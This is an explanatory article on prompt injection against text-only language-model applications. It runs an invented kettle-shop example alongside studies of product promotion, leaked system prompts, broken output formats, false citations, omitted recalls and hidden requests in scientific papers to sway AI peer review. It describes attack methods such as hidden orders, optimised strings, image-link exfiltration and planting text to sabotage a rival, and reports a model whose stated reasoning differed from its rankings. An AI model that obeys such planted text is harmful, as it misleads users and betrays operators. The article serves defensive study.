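# What prompt injection can do to an application that only writes text: product promotion, prompt leakage, format breaking and citation misattribution

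## How planted text reaches a model that can only write

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of the task its developer or user set. The name dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a form field and the database behind the form runs it. Much of the current worry is about agents, which are models that can send email, change files or run code for a person. When the non-profit security foundation OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list of risks to language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, described a move from models that generate content to agents that act.

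Many applications are still text-only, meaning they can return text but cannot call tools, send messages or run code. Examples include summarisers, search engines' written answers, spam classifiers and support chatbots with no access to customer accounts. An attacker who takes control of one can influence only the text it returns, but that is still useful to the attacker. They can make the application recommend a worse product, leave a bad review out of a summary, print the developer's private instructions, return output that the next program cannot read, or credit a claim to a source that never made it.

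Security practitioners rate the problem highly. Prompt injection came first in OWASP's August 2026 list for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the list, reports that a vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases count for the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach a database. That may be right, but another possible explanation for text-only applications is that people rarely file a vulnerability report when a chatbot recommends a poor product.

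### Three kettles, five pages, one string

In an invented example, a shopper who wants a quiet kettle asks a shopping assistant whether to buy the Arden, the Brisk or the Corvo. The assistant's code fetches five pages and numbers them. Page 1 is a consumer magazine's test of all three kettles. Pages 2, 3 and 4 are the manufacturers' product pages for the Arden, the Brisk and the Corvo, and page 5 collects buyers' reviews. The magazine found the Arden quietest and reported that the Corvo's lid leaks, which several buyers on page 5 also complain about. Each page is a source. Answering a question from documents fetched for it is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

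The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come before everything else the model reads. Here they ask for an impartial comparison drawn only from the five pages. They forbid any mention of a list of retailers that pay the shop a commission. And they require a reply in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read. On a good day the shopper's app receives this:

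```json
{
  "summary": "The Arden was the quietest in a magazine test. The Brisk costs less but makes more noise. Testers and buyers report leaks from the Corvo's lid.",
  "pick": "Arden",
  "sources": [1, 5]
}
```

The maker of the Corvo controls page 4 and nothing else.

To get a reply from the model, the code strips each page down to text, puts a page number in front of it, and joins all the pages to the system prompt and the shopper's question in one long string. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long, and replaces each token with a number. From this row of numbers, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, outputs one, adds it to the row, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Everything in the row goes through the same computation, including the developer's demand for impartiality and the sentence in which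 Corvo's maker praises the handle, and any token can shift the probabilities of the tokens that come later.

Applications use special tokens, supplied by the model provider, to mark where the developer's text and the user's text begin. Providers also train their models to give the developer's text precedence. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the precedence is a learned tendency, so nothing in the model can block an instruction because of its source. Databases solve the equivalent problem by having the programmer send the command and the values separately, so the engine never treats values as commands. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing of developer instructions and third-party data in one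 natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep them separate.

The markers that separate instructions from data did not help much in 2023. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 using its built-in role separation, with the instructions in the system slot and the untrusted data in the user slot. The tests covered every pairing of seven ordinary language tasks, with one as the real job and one as the attacker's. The simplest attack only added the attacker's task to the end of the data, yet it scored 0.62 on average, where 1 would mean perfect performance of the attacker's task. Three slightly more elaborate versions scored between 0.65 and 0.70. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds that a model is very likely to comply when planted text imitates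 the markers of a system message. If so, models of that period relied at least partly on how a passage looked, which anyone can imitate.

Those models are now outdated, and newer results show lower compliance. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models with web pages that contained injections, and compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Where the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The stripping step in the kettle assistant therefore probably removes cues that a model can use to resist injections. The two studies aren't a before-and-after comparison, however, because Liu and colleagues wrote their attacks for the experiment, while the injections on the public web mostly follow a few dozen stock templates.

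OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, its full entry on the subject from the previous edition, says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 advice is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the boundary will eventually fail.

### Who plants the text

In a direct injection, the person using the application types the instruction. For example, a shopper might ask the kettle assistant to ignore its rules and print them. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction in a page, email or document that the application later reads for a user.

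Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they point out, people had assumed that the attacker was the user. They showed that someone with no access to an application could steer it by planting instructions where its retrieval step would find them. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could also read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them. Under attack, the model sometimes misreported search results, displayed sources selectively, or ran further searches to find support for the planted claim. Greshake and colleagues expected undisclosed advertising to follow.

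The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* notes that most of this work was done manually on purpose-built setups. The work shows that such attacks can happen, but not how often they do. Greshake and colleagues also compare processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, but in a text-only application the planted text can change only the reply.

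An attacker can plant text on a public page, which they may push up the search rankings, or send it by email. A website can also add an instruction to the text a visitor copies, which the visitor then pastes into a chatbot. This counts as indirect injection because a third party wrote the instruction, even though it reaches the model inside the user's own message. No human needs to see the planted text in any of these cases. Liu and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who adds white text on a white background to a résumé, which the hiring manager misses and the PDF converter picks up.

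OWASP's earlier *LLM01* entry equated direct injection with jailbreaking. The 2025 entry treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, the form in which the input causes a model to disregard its safety rules entirely. It also no longer requires malice. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to expose machine-written applications, and an applicant triggers it by innocently using a model to polish a résumé.

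### A formal definition

Liu and colleagues start from a target task, the job the user wants done, with an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. Write $f$ for the model and $\oplus$ for the joining of two strings. Without an attack, the user receives $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$, and uses some method $\mathcal{A}$ to work it into the target data:

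$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The user now receives $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. Under this definition, a prompt injection attack modifies the data so that the application performs the injected task instead of the target task. The attacker cannot change $s^t$ or the model. Corvo's maker also cannot change four of the five pages in $x^t$, because they belong to other people.

The phrase "instead of" in the definition describes some attacks better than others. If page 4 made the assistant write a poem, the shopper would notice. A kettle maker would prefer the assistant to keep comparing kettles but get one field wrong. The definition allows this, because the injected task may be of the same type as the target task. Similarly, a spammer wants the spam filter to keep sorting messages but let one through. Liu and colleagues point out that checking whether the reply is a valid answer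 to the task misses attacks of this kind, though it would catch the poem.

The definition also requires an instruction, not just data. If page 4 only claims, falsely, that the Corvo won the magazine's test, that is a lie but not an injection, even though the assistant may repeat it and change its pick. The shopper could not tell the difference, but an experimenter has to in order to avoid counting ordinary sales talk as a successful attack.

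### What each failure changes

| Failure | Change in the kettle reply | Property lost | Who is harmed | Who could notice | Must the attacker see the output to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product promotion | "pick" becomes Corvo | Impartiality | Shopper, rival makers | Operator who reruns the request without page 4 | No |
| Slanted summary | "summary" omits the leaking lid | Impartiality | Shopper | Anyone who reads pages 1 and 5 | No |
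| Prompt leakage | "summary" contains the commission list | Confidentiality | Operator | Operator who searches replies for the system prompt | Yes |
| Format breaking | The JSON does not parse, or a field is missing | Usability | Operator, shopper | The operator's error log, at once | No |
| Citation misattribution | "sources" credits page 1 with a claim found only on page 4 | Provenance | Shopper, the magazine | Anyone who opens page 1 | No |

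The last column explains a good deal about who attempts what. Corvo's maker profits from a changed pick without ever seeing it, because the sale follows. A leaked system prompt on a stranger's screen earns the maker nothing, so leakage is mainly the business of people who type into the application themselves. (Perez and Ribeiro had already separated the hijacking of a model's goal from the leaking of its prompt.)

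These failures are hardest to notice when the reply looks normal. A broken JSON object stops a program, but a reply that picks the Corvo is well formed and might even be reasonable, and the shopper never sees the reply the model would have given without the planted text on page 4. One planted passage can also cause several failures at once, such as a changed pick and a false citation to support it.

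OWASP's list spreads these outcomes over several entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* includes prompt injection, misinformation, hidden context exposure and improper output handling among the ten. Product promotion has no entry of its own.

### Where "text-only" ends

Whether an application is text-only depends partly on what happens to its output. OWASP describes a summariser that reads a page with hidden instructions and inserts an image link into its summary. The link points to the attacker's server and contains parts of the private conversation in its address. When the chat window requests the image to display it, it sends those parts to the attacker. The "Yes" in the table then no longer holds, because an attacker who could not see the output now can. According to Invicti, the 2026 list explicitly covers display software that fetches outside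 resources automatically.

An application also does more than write text when it saves information to memory. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection copied into memory could persist between sessions, and Invicti reports that the 2026 list raises the same concern about stored memories and document collections used in RAG. If the kettle assistant saves a note that the shopper prefers Corvo products, the note will influence its answer when she asks about toasters next month, even if none of the pages it reads then contain planted text. The application's effects also go beyond text when another program executes its output as a command.

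The case is less clear when a person reads a reply and clicks a bad link. The harm can be just as real, but the application still counts as text-only because the person did the clicking. According to Invicti, OWASP now draws a similar boundary, with one list for models as components of an application and another for models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions.

### How to measure an attack and a detector

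Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the output shows the effect the attacker wanted. On its own, this rate can mislead because some outputs might have shown that effect without the attack. Suppose the assistant picks the Corvo kettle in 65 of 100 attacked runs and in 20 of 100 runs without the planted text. The attack then accounts for 45 percentage points, and the kettle's own merits account for the other 20. A paired run makes this comparison by sending the same request once with the suspect text and once without. Because models choose tokens partly at random, an experimenter needs many pairs.

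The figures published by Liu and colleagues measure how well the model performed the injected task rather than the success rate in this sense, so a model that obeys but does the task badly scores low. They therefore report a second number, which compares the attacked reply with the model's reply to the injected task alone. For their strongest attack, averaged over ten models, the first number was 0.62 and the second 0.78, so some of the apparent resistance was poor performance on the injected task.

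A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Liu and colleagues give 1% as an example of a tolerable maximum. Khodayari and colleagues used a keyword search on 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on only 9,676 pages. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would flag about 12 million harmless pages in that collection. The keyword search surely missed some injections, but unless it missed an enormous number, false alarms would still outnumber real injections.

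An entailment check tests whether a cited or summarised text supports a given statement. If the assistant cites page 1, the magazine's test, for the claim that the Corvo was quietest, the check should reject the citation. It would accept a citation to page 4, where the maker says the same, because it does not test whether the claim is true.

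## Product promotion: how planted text changes a recommendation

Text that Corvo's maker plants on page 4 has no effect unless the model reads it, and in a large shop or on the open web, most pages never reach the model. In many early experiments, the experimenters didn't test whether the doctored page would reach the model. They gave it to the model directly and measured only what happened next.

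### From a web page to a recommendation

Suppose the five pages in the kettle example were selected from thousands the shop has on file. A retriever scores every page against the shopper's question and keeps, say, the best ten. Some retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others, called dense retrievers, turn the question and each page into long lists of numbers and keep the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker, often a language model itself, then reads the ten pages and sorts them more carefully. The code keeps as many of the top pages as the application can handle, perhaps five, and passes them to the model that writes the answer, which must still recommend the Corvo over its rivals for the promotion to succeed.

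Planted text can fail at any of these steps. It changes the page, so the page may match the question less well and miss the first ten. The reranker may put it seventh, in which case the cut removes it. The chance of success is therefore a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{recommended}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{kept})$$

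A reranker can also help the attacker. If it is a language model, it reads the planted text too and may move page 4 from tenth place to second before the answering model reads anything.

### Orders, optimised strings and sales copy

The most direct method is to plant a sentence on page 4 that tells the model to recommend the Corvo. This sentence is usually invisible to human visitors. A second method is to plant an optimised string. A program tries many changes to a short run of tokens and keeps those that make a chosen reply more probable. The string often looks like gibberish. The usual search needs access to a model's internal numbers, but a string built on one model sometimes works on another.

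The third method is persuasive copy, which praises the Corvo, truthfully or not, but gives no instruction and so is not injection.

There is no sharp line between planted instructions and marketing copy. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that explicit instructions worked best against search engines, but that in some cases it was enough to address the model and praise the product. They also found that models favour text that closely matches the user's request. Such matching is good practice in conventional search optimisation, so it is hard to call it cheating when the reader is a language model. Other attackers have a second language model write the planted text, observe the result and revise, and the resulting text can look much like a product review.

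### The experiments of 2024

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, tested whether an optimised string could promote a product. They gave the model Llama-2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They ran this 200 times with the string added to the entry for the ColdBrew Master, priced at $199, and 200 times without it. The ColdBrew Master almost never appeared in the reply without the string, but usually came first with it.

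The list had the same order in all those runs, however. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled it, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in about 60%. For another machine, an $89 model that usually ranked second, the string now lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The first result had depended heavily on a fixed order, which no seller could count on, but they recovered much of the benefit by optimising the string against shuffled lists.

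In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues used real manufacturers' product pages, eight in each of 50 categories. A product scored 8 points if the reply mentioned it first, 7 if second, and so on, with 0 if the reply left it out. In each category, they targeted the product with the lowest average score by adding text to its page that an auxiliary model had written and revised. The targeted products' average score rose by 3.4 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 on GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 on Llama 3 70B, so the more capable of the two GPT models was easier to manipulate. Text written against GPT-4 Turbo also raised scores by 2.9 points when an online model from the search company Perplexity fetched the altered pages from links.

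Nestaas and colleagues attacked two finished products, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity's search engine. They published web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, and hid instructions on some of them. Bing recommended their invented camera in 34.0% of runs without an attack and 59.4% with one, close to the 57.9% for real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

In another test, the experimenters varied how many of four competing listings contained an attack. A seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but the engines recommended every product less often as more sellers attacked. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. When several pages contained attacks, Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything.

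Nestaas and colleagues' invented pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the test requests told the engine which website to search. The researchers acknowledge that this left out the retrieval step. They ran one test without this help, using their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked high in searches about the laboratory. They added a footnote calling the page the only reliable source on the laboratory's work, and it influenced both engines' answers. An attack can therefore succeed through an ordinary search if the page already ranks well, but a new kettle brand's page may not.

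### How many attacks survive retrieval

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a full recommendation pipeline using shopping queries and product descriptions from an Amazon dataset. A retriever kept ten products, a language model reranked them, and the top five went to a language model that recommended three. For each query, they attacked a product that the reranker normally placed sixth or tenth. Without an attack, these products were cut before the final model could read about them. An attack succeeded if the product was among the three recommendations.

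They tested seven published attacks in two ways. In the frozen set-up, the doctored description simply replaced the original in the retriever's list, as in earlier studies. In the full pipeline, it went back into the collection and the retriever had to find it again. The reranker ran in both. These are the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over a word-counting retriever and a dense one:

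| Attack | Retrieved, full pipeline | Kept after the cut, full pipeline | Recommended, frozen set-up | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to the model | 59% | 21% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE-Reason (written by a model) | 95% | 68% | 50% | 54% |
| CORE-Review (written by a model) | 92% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| TAP (written by a model) | 88% | 43% | 57% | 40% |
| Three kinds of optimised string | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

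For the fixed order, the three terms are about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.15. Most of the loss occurs before the answering model receives the page. Adding the same block of instructions to every description makes each one less relevant to the shopper's query, so the retriever drops two in five.

CORE-Reason did slightly better in the full pipeline than in the frozen one. Its text repeats the shopper's query, which raises its ranking in the retriever. It is also the attack most like keyword stuffing.

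The 0.72 is less impressive than it looks because the answering model recommended three products out of five, so a product picked at random from those five would succeed 60% of the time. Once among the five, products promoted by the fixed order and the two CORE attacks were recommended 72% to 79% of the time, so much of these attacks' success came from their effect on the reranker. Only TAP, the revising method that Pfrommer and colleagues had used, did far better than chance at the last step, with about 94%.

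Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier protocols substantially overstated the danger. This holds for the fixed order and for TAP. The strongest earlier attacks claimed about 80% success, and no attack in these tests came near that. But the optimised strings already succeeded only 1–2% of the time in the frozen set-up, so retrieval cannot explain their failure. Leaving out the reranker, as earlier studies did, understates the danger. In a separate test, adding one raised average success by 16.5 percentage points, and the cut to five pages then lowered it by 4.6.

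The study used one small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and answering model, partly because it is easy to attack. The products had only titles and descriptions. A real shop also has star ratings, sales figures and returns, which a seller cannot change by editing a page, so the rates could be lower there.

Yin and colleagues also tried filters that scan each description for injections. All three ready-made filters missed nearly every instance of the two CORE attacks. A filter that they trained on examples from 104 queries caught nearly every attack, but in a realistic mix of about nine clean descriptions for each doctored one, roughly three in ten of its alarms were false. The training examples came from the same attacks used in the test, so the result may not carry over to new attacks.

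### What harmless rewriting achieves

Without planting instructions, a seller can still rewrite a page to try to move it up in a language model's answer, and companies now sell this service. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested nine such methods, including a more authoritative tone, added statistics, simpler language and a summary at the top of the page. They measured how many places earlier a model cited the rewritten page. The tests covered three kinds of product (general retail, video games and books) and three kinds of question answering.

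Three of the 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant gain on GPT-4o mini. The largest gain was 0.36 of a place, from adding a summary to retail pages. No method gave a significant gain on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all of them lowered the average position of retail products.

Position in the model's input mattered much more. When Puerto and colleagues left a retail page unchanged but moved it to the front of the ten pages that GPT-4o mini read, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier. Sellers would therefore gain more from ranking higher in search than from rewriting their pages for the model. The small gains from rewriting also shrank as more sellers adopted the same method, since one page can only move up if another moves down.

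Yin and colleagues found that their answering model also favoured doctored products that came earlier in its input, but their reranker favoured those that came later. A position that helps a product at one step can therefore hurt it at the next, and the seller doesn't control the position at either step.

### When an order to recommend backfires

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had tried to bias assistants' recommendations with hidden instructions. The instructions may have had the opposite effect for some of them. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, found that an instruction to recommend a product can make some models recommend it less.

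Paeng, an independent researcher, assembled 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands. Four of them concerned the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with good specifications. Without the documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended it in 100 runs each, so any recommendation had to come from the documents. Paeng altered one of the four, a blog review, then put all 40 documents directly into the model's input, with no retrieval step, and counted how often the model ranked the product first or second.

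One version of the review contained an order to recommend the earbuds. Another used only persuasion: emotional stories, claims to be the latest thing in 2026, and a ranking by a self-proclaimed expert. A third combined both and added a clickbait opening and padding that tripled the review's length.

| Model | Runs per version | Original review | Order only | Persuasion only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
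| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% |

The order more than doubled the rate on GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 54% to 8% on Opus. In the combined version, Opus never put the product in its top two in 50 runs (the 95% confidence interval extends to 7%). Sonnet's fall from 26% to 8% is weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.031 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Three newer GPT models also recommended the product much more often when the review contained the order, though Paeng tested them only with the padded versions. The difference between the two model families is therefore probably not specific to one old GPT model.

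A model that ignored the doctored review would also recommend the product less, because it would have one fewer favourable document. To measure this effect, Paeng replaced the review with one of an unrelated brand. Opus then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of runs, compared with 0% for the combined version and 8% for the order alone. The doctored page therefore seems to have hurt the brand more than losing a favourable review would, even though the brand's three other pages were honest. Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand, but adds that a reaction to keywords would explain the results equally well.

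The same check gives a different result for Sonnet. It recommended the earbuds in 8% of runs without the doctored review, the same rate as with the order in place. The combined version's 2% is too close to 8% to show a real difference in 50 runs. Sonnet may simply have ignored the page. The evidence that a model did more than ignore the page, and penalised the product, comes mainly from Opus. The combined version also lowered Opus's recommendation rate for Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. Its rate for Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance.

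None of this was visible in the replies. No Claude model refused to answer, and the models recommended other brands in place of the Edifier earbuds. In a further test, Paeng made Opus state whether each document contained an injection. Opus found the injection in every run, and in 96% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that it would disregard the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. It then placed the Edifier earbuds in its top two in 4% of runs.

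Instructions in the system prompt helped only partly. Opus recovered to 20% when the prompt told it to watch for injections. It reached 36% when the prompt didn't mention injections and instead told it to judge products by noise cancelling, battery, codec, water resistance and price.

The paper attributes the effect to safety training. That is plausible, but OpenAI also trains its models for safety, and the experiment did not vary training. It compared two companies' products, which differ in many ways. Haiku, from the same family as Opus, showed no backfire, and model size could explain that as well as training could. The test covered only one kind of product, in one language.

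### Harming a rival on purpose

If an order to recommend the Corvo makes some assistants stop recommending it, the maker of the competing Brisk could exploit this by publishing a glowing Corvo review with such an order hidden in it. Paeng raises this possibility but doesn't claim it would work in a deployed system.

The experiment is closer to the scenario than that caution suggests. The doctored document was a blog review, and the model would have received the same text whether a friend or a rival of the brand had altered it. But nobody has shown that the review would be retrieved. Yin and colleagues found that a fixed order made two in five descriptions lose their place at that step. The saboteur would also need to know which model the shop uses, because on the GPT models in Paeng's tests the same review would have promoted the victim's product.

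Ignoring a planted instruction and weighing the remaining text as usual would be better for both the shopper and the brand than penalising the brand, and Opus wrote in its reasoning that it would do this. A penalty has some merit. A shopper who caught a kettle maker slipping instructions to a shop's staff might well stop trusting its other claims, and sellers who expected a penalty would plant fewer instructions. But this reasoning applies only when the brand is known to have planted the text. Anyone can post a review, so the penalty falls on whichever brand the planted text names, whether or not that brand was responsible. The shopper may also miss a good product, since Opus had picked the Edifier earbuds in more than half of the clean runs, presumably for good reasons.

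A cruder tactic is to plant text that discredits a competitor directly, for example by calling its website unsafe, as Nestaas and colleagues point out. Conventional search optimisation has no clear counterpart, since a site owner can do little to push a rival's page down.

### Detecting promotion

A shopper who sees the assistant pick the Corvo has learned very little about page 4. Suppose that the assistant picks the Corvo in 20 of 100 runs when page 4 is clean and in 55 of 100 when it contains planted text, and that one such page in a hundred contains any. By Bayes' rule, the probability of planted text after a single Corvo pick is

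$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.55}{0.01 \times 0.55 + 0.99 \times 0.20} \approx 0.027$$

Seeing the product recommended raises the probability from 1% to 2.7% that planted text influenced the reply. Reading the reply more closely does not help much because, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, nobody can know what the correct ranking would have been without the unmanipulated pages. Planted text that backfires is even harder to detect, because the affected product is missing from the reply.

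The operator can do better with paired runs. In the example, the planted text raised the rate by 35 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.064$$

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 22 to 48 points. Chance is a poor explanation for a difference that size. Its exact size remains uncertain, though: the text may have doubled the Corvo's share or more than tripled it. With 4 picks in 20 runs against 11 in 20, the difference would still be 35 points, but the interval would stretch from 7 to 63.

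True pairs give a tighter answer. The operator keeps everything else the same within a pair, including the order of the pages, and counts the pairs in which the two runs disagree. Say that in $b = 40$ of $n = 100$ pairs only the run with the planted text picked the Corvo, and in $c = 5$ pairs only the run without it did. The difference is again $(b - c)/n = 0.35$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.057$$

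which narrows the interval to about 24 to 46 points. The operator should keep the sign of the difference. An attack success rate can't fall below zero, so it would record Paeng's result on Opus as a failed attack and miss the harm to the brand.

Choosing what to remove is hard. Deleting all of page 4 also deletes the Corvo's price and capacity, so the assistant might drop the kettle for lack of facts. Cutting only the suspect passage avoids this problem, but the operator has to have found the passage first. Where possible, it is worth running three versions, with the page intact, the passage cut and the page gone, much as Paeng did.

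The planted text may also be on a page that has nothing to do with the Corvo. Nestaas and colleagues planted an instruction on one page to promote another page, an invented newspaper. Bing cited only the newspaper in up to a quarter of runs, and in 80% of those its answer did not mention the page that contained the instruction. An operator who suspects promotion therefore has to remove each page in turn, including pages whose owners have no apparent stake in the recommendation.

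Shuffling the pages from pair to pair shows how much of an effect comes from position. If the Corvo wins only when page 4 comes first, position is at least part of the cause. Shuffling alone is not a defence. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) confirmed that two earlier attacks mostly failed when the attacker controlled one review in 100 and did not know the order, with success rates of 7.0% and 0.2% on a Llama 4 model. They then optimised a string to work in any order, and it succeeded nearly every time in most of their tests. Like the 2024 experiments, these tests assumed that the doctored text had already reached the model.

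Swapping brand names separates the effect of a page from the model's existing bias towards a brand. Pfrommer and colleagues had a language model rewrite each page to describe a competitor's product, then tested the combinations in shuffled order. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended on the brand name and hardly on the page, while Mixtral 8x22's depended most on position. In the kettle shop, the operator would put the Arden's name on page 4 and the Corvo's on page 2. If the Corvo still wins, the model probably favours the brand, but if the Arden now wins, page 4's text is responsible. The swap has to include the planted sentence, because an instruction that still named the Corvo would promote it from any page.

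These tests can show that a passage changed the recommendation, but not that the passage was an injection. In Paeng's experiment, persuasive text alone raised Sonnet's recommendation rate from 26% to 70%, a larger rise than the injected instruction alone produced in any model tested that way. A paired run would flag both kinds of text, so someone still has to read the passage and decide whether it gives the model an instruction or only praises the product.

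Only the operator can run most of these tests, because shoppers and outside researchers cannot remove a page from a shop's pipeline and can only ask questions and record the answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI-generated product recommendations, notes that most earlier research sent researcher-written queries to models through APIs, not through the products that consumers use. There is therefore still little data on how often planted text changes what real shoppers see.

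## Biased summaries and verdicts: when a document instructs its own reader

In the kettle shop, Corvo's maker needed the retriever to select its page, which then had to compete with four others. A model that summarises or grades often reads only one document, such as an email, a court filing or a scientific paper. The person who wants the summary supplies that document, so its author doesn't need a retriever to select it, and there may be no other text to contradict the planted instruction.

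### A recall that disappears

Suppose that the lid of some Corvo kettles can spring open and scald people, and the maker has to recall them. It puts a notice on its product page, as the law requires, but also hides a line telling language models to leave the notice out. A shopper who asks for a summary of the page reads this:

> The Corvo holds 1.7 litres and boils in about three minutes. It costs £45 and comes with a two-year guarantee.

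All of this is true, and the page supports every word of it.

Planted text can affect a summary or verdict in four ways. It can add a statement, such as a safety award the Corvo never won. It can remove a fact, as it did here. It can change the tone, so that a scalding hazard becomes "a minor issue with the lid". Or it can change a score, for instance if the shop has a model grade each product page from 1 to 10.

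Omission is the hardest manipulation to detect. The shopper can look up an award, may distrust a gushing tone, and can compare a score with those of similar kettles, but if the summary omits a recall, she has no claim to check. The omission could also be innocent, because a two-sentence summary of a long page must leave out nearly everything, and a model might drop the recall by mistake even without an injected instruction. She could find the notice by reading the page, but she asked for a summary to avoid doing that.

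### Hidden requests in scientific papers

Journals and conferences have researchers review each other's papers, and some reviewers have a chatbot write the review, often against the rules. In mid-2025, it emerged that some authors had anticipated this and put requests for favourable reviews in their papers on the preprint site arXiv, in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, says that the newspaper Nikkei traced such papers to 14 institutions in eight countries and that a researcher named Lin counted 18 manuscripts.

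Small early tests suggested that these attempts did little. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found that hidden prompts did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one of the real prompts on two papers. The model still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to. Its average ratings without the prompt were already 8.3 and 8, so a request for a positive review could hardly raise them.

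In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) ran a much larger test, using 1,000 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Each model received the text of a paper and filled in the conference's review form, including a rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). The system prompt included the information that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Keuper then repeated the reviews with two sentences added before the paper's text, containing praise for the paper and a request for high scores, and again with two sentences containing a statement that the paper was bad and a request for low scores.

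The table gives the share of papers that six of the ten models rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Hostile injection | Ratings not on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
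| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |

Most of the commercial models already accepted nearly every paper, so the favourable text could raise their acceptance rates very little. Its effect is clearest in GPT-5-mini, which went from accepting only about half of the papers to accepting all of them. The hostile text had more acceptances to reverse, so it better shows how much injected text can control the verdict. Three of the models in the table went from accepting most papers to accepting none.

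The planted instructions hardly affected DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, but these models aren't good reviewers. More than half of their ratings were numbers the form doesn't offer, most often 4. They may have resisted the planted instructions only because they were bad at following any instructions, including the developer's.

In this experiment, Keuper put the injection directly into the model's input, whereas a real author would have to hide it in the PDF. In a separate test of that step, white and tiny text reached ChatGPT and two tools that read the text stored in a PDF. It did not reach Gemini's website, or one of those tools when it received an image of the page. So an author's chances of success depend partly on which service the reviewer uses.

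A second large test, reported in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found a much smaller effect. A request for a positive review without any negatives raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. Lin gives a possible rise from 5.34 to 7.99, and part of the difference may be that those ratings started lower.

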